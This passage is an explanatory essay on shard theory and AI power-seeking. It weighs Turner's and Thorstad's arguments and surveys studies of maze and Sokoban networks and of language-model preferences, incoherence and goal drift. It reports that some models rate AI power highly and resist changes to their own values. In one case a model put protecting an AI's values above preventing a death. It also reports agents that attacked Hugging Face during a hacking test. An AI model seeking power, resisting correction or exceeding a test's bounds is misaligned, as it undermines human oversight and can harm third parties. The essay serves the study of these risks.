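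$$\#\{\theta : f(B \mid \theta) > f(A \mid \theta)\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta : f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta)\}$$

where both counts run over the arrangements of the same numbers.

Suppose a clumsy agent eats each food with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the food's number. If the apple's number is 4 and the others are 0, the agent eats the apple about 95% of the time. If the apple's number is swapped with that of any pantry food, the agent eats from the pantry about 98% of the time. Three of the four possible positions for the 4 therefore favour the pantry, so $n = 3$. The agent fails to get its favourite food about 5% of the time, yet most arrangements of its tastes lead it to the key. An agent that always ate the food it liked least would also meet the condition, since its least favourite food is usually in the pantry.

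### When an agent made of shards is retargetable

Whether an agent made of shards meets the condition depends on what activates its shards. Suppose the agent has a shard for each of four foods and, as in the made-up rule for adding up bids, eats the food with the highest score, which is the shard's activation $a_i(c)$ times its bid $b_i$. The apple is in view, so its shard is fully active. The other three foods are in a shut pantry, so their shards are active only to degree 0.1. One food gets a bid of 4 and the rest get 1.

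If the apple gets the 4, it scores 4 and each pantry food scores 0.1, so the agent eats the apple. If the juice gets the 4, the apple scores 1 and the juice scores 0.4, so the agent still eats the apple. It eats the apple whichever food gets the 4. The agent isn't retargetable in this context, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

If the agent pictures what is in the pantry, the other shards might become active to degree 0.5. Juice with a bid of 4 then scores 4 × 0.5 = 2 and beats the apple's 1, so the agent goes to find the key. Three of the four arrangements now lead to the pantry. In this example, the condition holds once the activation passes 1/4. The theorem may therefore apply to an agent that imagines distant options vividly, but not to one that responds only to what is in front of it.

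The setting can also be the reward that developers give in training. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that different reward settings would train different goals into an agent, and that real trained agents might then be retargetable towards outcomes that require power. The speculation fits shard theory well, since reward for fetching juice should produce a juice-shard and reward for fetching cake a cake-shard. But a reward can shape the agent only if the agent gets it during training. If the agent never opens the pantry, a reward for drinking the juice changes nothing, and the agent may go on eating apples.

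Values about one's own conduct fit the theorem less easily. If the newspaper columnist refuses to lie whatever happens afterwards, changing how much she likes each consequence won't change her answer. One could instead rearrange her ratings of acts, so that flattery scores 10 and honesty 0. But the theorem would then apply only if more kinds of highly rated acts involved gaining power than didn't, and the fact that power keeps options open doesn't guarantee that.

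### Counting goals

Even for agents that meet the condition, the theorem counts arrangements of goals without giving their probabilities. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this is one of several gaps between such theorems and the conclusion that AI systems will disempower humanity. He mainly discusses the 2021 theorem, but the 2022 one also counts arrangements.

He distinguishes two readings of what is true for "most" rewards. It could be a claim about how a given agent will behave. But the agent acts on the goals it has, or on its own uncertainty about them, so what it would do if its goals were rearranged is irrelevant to its behavior. It could also be a claim about how easily the agent could have ended up with other goals. That depends on how developers choose the reward, which the theorem leaves out. Developers don't choose at random, so what is true of most rewards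 may not be true of the one they pick.

Thorstad gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the true moral values of these acts would give one of the last three the highest value, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which an AI does harmless things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same kind of theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. A sensible AI might regard all these states as much the same, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. If the result does hold, developers could easily get rid of a dangerous AI by telling it about Dreamland.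 In the pantry example, putting ten numbered apples on the table and treating each as a separate outcome would make most arrangements favour staying in the kitchen.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about convergence often conflate. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals, the second is that many agents will pursue it, and the third is that many will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A theorem that supports the first claim, or shows that agents tend to avoid shutdown, falls far short of establishing the third.

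He also doubts that training will produce agents with so little concern for people. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if its training had rewarded it for faster cures, because an agent can describe a value that seldom affects its decisions.

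Thorstad's criticism succeeds against anyone who infers from the theorems alone that AI systems will probably seize power. The theorems still have some use. If most settings lead to the pantry, developers who want an agent to stay in the kitchen can't leave the setting to chance, and Thorstad grants that they would need to use some judgement. How much this should worry them depends on how precisely they can choose an agent's values by choosing its rewards. On Turner's account of reinforcement, they have rather loose control, because a reward can strengthen computations they didn't have in mind.

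### Power for its own sake

Reinforcement could also make an agent value power for its own sake, which Turner, writing as turntrout in 2024, calls intrinsic power-seeking. Turner argues that people will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision, and that this training will strengthen whatever behaviour completes tasks. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so reward will repeatedly strengthen the computations the AI uses to gain it. Turner thinks there is "a decent chance" that some of these computations will come to favour power for the AI itself and not only for the user's benefit.

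An AI that runs a company's computers might start most jobs by obtaining passwords, extra processing time or permission to change files. If jobs tend to go better after it does this, it may acquire a shard for gaining access. Like the baby's habit of turning towards juice, this shard could activate whenever a password is available, without representing what the access is for.

Even if gaining power often came before reward, training on average strengthens it only if it earns more reward than the alternative, as with the candy shard. If jobs went equally well without the extra passwords, training would not systematically push the AI to collect them. So the habit of gaining power should form where power is useful, but it may then persist where it isn't. The habit may also extend itself, as the juice-shard does, because an AI with more access can take on more jobs in which access leads to reward.

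The doubtful step is the inference that an AI that seeks power for a task will also seek it for itself. In training, the AI gained access at a user's request, and the request may become part of what activates the shard. If so, the AI would collect passwords when given a job and ignore them otherwise. Developers could try to encourage this by including many situations in training where the AI could gain access that nobody needs, and penalizing it for doing so. Whether the shard would stay within those limits in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

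Carlsmith also considers it a real possibility that AI systems will come to value power for itself, but points out that this argument differs from the traditional one, which hardly depends on which goals training produces. This one is a prediction that training will produce a particular goal, and people can assess it only by looking closely at how AI systems acquire their motives. The two kinds of power-seeking can also reinforce each other. Someone who loves money for its own sake will invest it to make more, and an AI that valued power for itself would likewise have a reason to use its power to gain more.

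To tell them apart, we can watch what an agent does when gaining power would not help. Suppose the paperclip robot has 30 steps left before the factory closes for good. If it wants control of the second machine only to make more paperclips, it will stay where it is and make 30. If training has made taking over machines a strong enough habit, it will spend 20 steps on the takeover and finish with 20 paperclips. Making the paperclip shard give less weight to the distant future would stop the first robot from seeking power in longer shifts, but would not stop the second.

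## What trained networks show

An experimenter can distinguish a value that promotes an outcome from a triggered habit by separately changing the trigger and what the usual act achieves. If an agent drinks whenever it sees a pouch of juice, she could put the pouch behind glass, where the agent can still see it, or hide it in a cupboard that the agent knows about and can open.

| Agent | Juice in view but behind glass | Juice out of sight but within reach |
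|---|---|---|
| **Always-on promoter** | Looks for another way to get juice, or gives up | Fetches the juice |
| **Triggered promoter** | Looks for another way to get juice, or gives up | Does nothing until something brings juice to mind |
| **Triggered habit** | Reaches for the juice | Does nothing |

Hiding the juice shows whether the value needs a trigger, but it can't distinguish a triggered promoter from a habit, because neither acts when the juice is hidden. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change what the act achieves, as the four tests of promotion do, and make sure the agent notices the change. An agent that promotes drinking juice will still reach for the juice if it doesn't see the glass blocking it.

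### Cheese in the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, looked inside a maze-solving network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Another team had trained the network on 100,000 mazes using PPO. At each step the network received a picture of the maze and chose a direction. It got a reward of 10 when it reached a piece of cheese, which ended the run. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right.

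Mini and colleagues then moved the cheese. In some mazes the network still reached it, and in others it headed towards the top right instead. They collected about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right diverge at some square, and the network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy which way the network would go, using the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps.

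An agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would consider only the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. Cheese that is two squares away in the picture but thirty steps away on foot should deter it. If the network is still drawn to cheese that is close in the picture, that closeness is working like a trigger. The evidence is a correlation across mazes, but the pattern mostly held in more than a dozen similar networks.

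The network may walk to an empty corner because doing so used to lead to cheese, much like reaching for juice behind glass. Or training may have given it a second goal, being in the corner, which it pursues fairly well. One could test this by blocking its way and seeing whether it took another route, but these mazes have only one route between any two squares. They also contain only one piece of cheese, so the network never has to choose between more cheese and less.

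### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at the grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

They tested these channels by replacing their values with those the network computes for a different maze. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, though they also carry something else.

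The researchers could also redirect the network by setting a single number in one of the channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that layer, to 5.5. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese, although it was harder to send it far from its usual path to the top right. To measure their control, the researchers took the typical probability of each correct step towards a target and averaged this over all the squares in small mazes. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, a network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

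In another experiment, the researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the network less likely to. Subtracting the cheese difference while adding the corner difference produced both effects.

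Shard theory suggests that researchers should be able to adjust two influences separately. But if the edit changed how much the network values cheese, it should work in both directions, and it doesn't. Subtracting the difference often has the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. One commenter asked why the researchers treated the channel they edited as part of a motivation, when it might only record where the cheese is. Similarly, telling a guard dog that the burglar is in the garden changes where the dog runs, but not what it cares about. On this reading, the researchers found the cheese-shard's input, and the shard itself is whatever turns that location into a move.

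A later student project examined deeper layers of the same network and found channels that indicate which direction to move. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right area, and often lead to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. So the network can represent the cheese's location without acting on it.

The maze study is good evidence that training with one simple reward can produce more than one influence on behaviour, and that features of the situation affect which one controls it. This is a large part of what shard theorists claim. The study provides no evidence of anything like bids on plans, and it can't show whether the network would promote getting cheese if it had a choice of means.

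### A network that plans

The means do vary in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto goal squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) describes how a network that plays the game builds a plan before it moves. Some of the network's channels represent the direction in which it will push a box from each square. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a learned world model. The network extends a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When the plan runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that a different plan can replace it.

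Within a puzzle, this network passes the second test of promotion, because it drops a route that won't work and finds one that will. It also partly answers a doubt in *Disentangling Shard Theory* about how training would produce a planner instead of more habits. Training can do so, at least in a game where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In the cheese mazes, heading up and to the right nearly always worked, so planning was less necessary.

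### Which outcome would you prefer?

Language models first learn to predict text and then receive further training, often with rewards, to act as assistants. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 of these models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a list of 500 outcomes that included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question many times, with the options in both orders.

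They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. They let every outcome $x$ have an average utility $m_x$ and some random variation with variance $v_x$. The model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For example, if $x$ is one point better than $y$ and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

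Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to rating a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

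Two further experiments come closer to testing whether models promote outcomes. In the first, the researchers described 20 situations that could each lead to a good or a bad result with different probabilities. Larger models tended to rate a situation by its likely results, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. In the second, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

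But the models only judged descriptions. Nobody tested whether they would save the painting if given a way to do it. A model could rank outcomes consistently without acting to bring them about.

In the models' answers, outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion tended to have moderately high utility, regardless of how capable the model was. More capable models mostly rated coercive power low, with some exceptions. They also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their stronger preferences. Omohundro would have predicted this, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't mean the models actively resist retraining.

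A model's preferences can also be consistent at any one moment and still reverse over time. When the researchers offered GPT-4o \$1,000 now or a different amount later, its answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, which also describes many people. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an agent values money $n$ months away at $1/(1+n)$ of its face value. Offered \$1,000 today or \$1,500 next month, it compares \$1,000 with \$750 and takes the money today. If offered the same choice a year in advance, it would compare \$77 with \$107 and choose to wait. If it could commit itself a year ahead, it would lock in a choice that it would later want to reverse.

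### The same choice in a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when prompts were translated, reworded or preceded by unrelated text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that such checks don't vary the task a model is working on. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason at some length before choosing.

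The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of rankings. This is unsurprising for a list that ranges from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Still, about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which the models traded outcomes against each other changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

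If a shift of that size affected an agent's choices, it could leave the agent worse off. Turner's agent that values dogs and diamonds would value a dog at 1.58 diamonds near the kennel and 0.64 near the jeweller. That difference is enough to make it choose mostly dogs on Monday and mostly diamonds on Tuesday, and end up with fewer of both than it could have had.

The figure of 2.47 probably overstates the instability, because it compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, and noise alone would separate them somewhat. Ratios also become erratic when the outcome in the denominator has near-zero utility. Averaging over pairs of contexts instead gives a typical shift of a factor of 1.55.

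Some of the shifts affect the choices that matter most for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. It was also the most context-sensitive of the five models. About 33% of its comparisons between contexts showed a significant change in rank, compared with 12% for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

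Wording mattered much less than the task. In a second experiment, the models ranked countries by qualities such as how democratic they are or how good their "vibes" are. For one model, changing the task significantly altered the rankings in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30.

Under the made-up rule for adding up bids, we would see this pattern if the task changed how active each shard is. Strong preferences would win in every context, while close contests would depend on the context. However, Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the reader of a Reddit post would expect. They suspect that the differences come from the varied texts that models learn to predict rather than from later training to be an assistant. If so, the values would be context-triggered, but reinforcement wouldn't have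 made them so.

Models are also inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. If she would pay \$30 for one item and \$20 for another, she should want \$10 to swap the first for the second. The models' estimates were too inconsistent for one utility function to summarise them. This isn't direct evidence about what the models themselves value.

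### A better cause and the same essay

Changing the task tests the trigger, as hiding the juice does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, changed the outcome instead. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The choices were so consistent that a utility ranking for each model predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices.

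Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. Half the prompts used an outcome that the model ranked high, and the other half used one that it ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the results without being told which kind of outcome each prompt had used.

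If the models promoted the outcomes they preferred, they should have worked harder for them. Leaving out ties, their work for the preferred outcome was better in 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed reliably better work for the preferred outcome.

The models could do better work than this. When the researchers added a plea to the prompt stressing how important it was to perform well, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" had a smaller effect, with a win rate of 61.2%. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, and it won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that had no sponsor.

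These results are evidence that the models don't pass the first test of promotion, at least for this kind of behaviour. The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, and then they would have had no reason to try harder even if they wanted to promote its cause. But they did respond to harmful causes, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor. One explanation is that later training gave them an aversion to helping with harmful projects, triggered when such a project is mentioned, but no matching drive to help the causes they rank highly.

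It is also possible that being asked to compare two outcomes is itself the trigger. A preference might influence a model when it has to choose between outcomes, but not when an essay request mentions one in passing. Or the ranking might have nothing to do with motivation. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A test of the first could have the model stop halfway through the essay and write about what the outcome would mean, then check whether the second half improved.

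The gap may also be narrower elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of the models' work.

### Wrong in the same way or in a different way each time

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail like that or just behave erratically. They had models attempt each task at least 30 times, and split the average error into two parts:

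$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but even among many attempts at the same question, the longer half were more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time, which one would not expect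 of a system with a settled goal of staying on.

The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

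A model's incoherence can rise because its bias has fallen, even if the model is no more erratic. Suppose the right answer is 0. One model's answers average 3 with a variance of 1, so its error is $9 + 1 = 10$ and its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 10%. A better model's answers average 0.5 with the same variance. Its error is only $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, but its incoherence is 80%.

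Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they note that in their tasks the training objective matched what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable. This is the case that worries people about promoters. The models in the study all date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

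They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could develop over time amount to optimizing a fixed quantity, so a system won't become an optimizer without considerable effort. This is a counting argument, like those Thorstad criticises, though it supports the opposite conclusion. But developers don't choose networks at random, and they are putting considerable effort into training systems that complete long tasks.

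*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* measure different kinds of coherence, so their seemingly opposed findings about whether larger models are more coherent need not conflict. In the first, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices between outcomes fit a single ranking, whatever that ranking is. In the second, Hägele and colleagues tested whether repeated attempts at a task go wrong in the same way. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still give a different answer to a hard chemistry question each time.

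Neither measure amounts to promotion. A woman who promotes a reconciliation between her friends may phone them one day and invite them to dinner another, depending on what she thinks will work. A researcher who scored only her acts would find her incoherent. Someone who always phones, even after her friends have stopped answering, acts coherently, but out of habit.

### Holding on to a goal

Promoting an outcome over a long task also requires an agent to keep the same goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models are told to maximize a made-up hedge fund's profits by trading stocks. Recent models mostly kept this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker model that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted too.

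The experiment shows that a record of another agent's conduct can be a strong enough context to make a model pursue a different goal, even when it can still see the original instructions. An agent like this might pursue a goal very effectively on its own, then lose it after taking over work from an agent that had drifted from it. Because the goal came from the instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether values from training last.

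AI agents have also pursued goals by unexpected means outside their intended tasks. Agents at OpenAI attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. Their behaviour looks more like planning towards a result than a reflex, but that result concerned the test they were taking and need not reflect any lasting value.

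### When the plan is in writing

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act. In March 2026, someone asked what to make of shard theory in light of such agents and thought it a good time to revisit the theory. Discussion in 2022 had to be quite abstract, but written reasoning gives an imperfect view of how a model reaches a decision.

The respondent who expected later systems to become maximizers thought shard theory had always described animals better than adult humans, who reflect more. The respondent added that greater intelligence could also change how a system treats reward. Most people don't aim at reward itself, though some do when they set out to have as much fun as possible. A clever enough network could form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue reward.

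Explicit plans don't by themselves conflict with shard theory. Pope and Turner's account includes a planner and allows an agent's thoughts to activate shards. When a model writes "I could ask the user for the password", that sentence becomes part of the context for whatever it writes next. It may activate a shard for gaining access, or one for respecting people's privacy, and either could influence whether the model goes on to develop the idea or drops it. Even when the model writes out its plan, whatever favours one plan over another is still in the weights.

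Written plans could make context matter less, because a model that writes down its goal at the start can return to it later. But plans could also add new triggers, since the model may respond to any sentence it writes. Longer reasoning leads to more varied errors, which suggests that this effect can be considerable. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the task changed how the models reasoned as well as what they chose. The models settled on an answer about halfway through their reasoning when writing a news article, but only in the last third when there was no surrounding task.

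Researchers can run the experiment with the juice and the glass more directly on a model that reasons in writing. They could insert a sentence into its reasoning that says the usual method no longer works, then see whether the model looks for another. If it acknowledges the sentence but carries on with the usual method, it is following a habit, even if its reasoning sounds like a plan.

### Rats, juice and other people's ideas

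The evidence behind shard theory's account of people is strongest for simple learning from reward. Over a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that opened when they stepped on a switch, and the cats learned to step on it. Later, researchers placed electrodes in parts of rats' brains connected to the reward system and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. The rats pressed it until exhausted and ignored food and water even when starving.

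Turner's account of reinforcement also predicts that the rats would press the lever, because the current had repeatedly strengthened that act. Their behavior is therefore not clear evidence that animals pursue reward itself.

People respond to triggers too. Anderson and colleagues (2016) had people search for coloured circles and paid them for finding certain colours. Afterwards, the colours that had earned money caught people's attention immediately, and more strongly in those who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. This learned influence affects what a person notices before she makes any plan.

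People can also direct their attention deliberately. A student can decide to concentrate on a dull lecture, and a partly separate network in the brain helps her do so until a smell of smoke interrupts her. Shard theory explains this interruption better than it explains her decision to concentrate. But deliberate goals don't reliably override impulses. Dieting is hard, and people can plan to be healthy for decades and still eat candy. This counts against the idea that a more strategic shard will soon take control, at least in people.

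People also learn much of what they value from other people. Children imitate adults from infancy, and most of the ideas in an adult's long-term plans come from what she has seen or heard rather than from her own rewards. The story of the baby and the juice leaves out this learning from others. Language models depend on it even more than people do, because they learn to imitate an enormous amount of human writing before they receive any reward. A model may write about loving juice without anything like the baby's history of drinking it.

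The rewards also differ. The first glass of juice tastes wonderful, the second is all right and the third is unpleasant, so the baby's body limits how much juice she learns to seek. The maze network got the same 10 points for its thousandth piece of cheese as for its first. Developers can build a limit into a reward, as Grietzer suggests for kindness, but they have to decide to do so. If human values are often limited because human appetites are, the fact that most people don't try to maximize anything is weak evidence that networks won't.

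What a learner comes to value also depends on its structure. A puppy and a child raised in the same house will value quite different things, although their brains share most of their parts. A language model has far less in common with the child than the puppy does.
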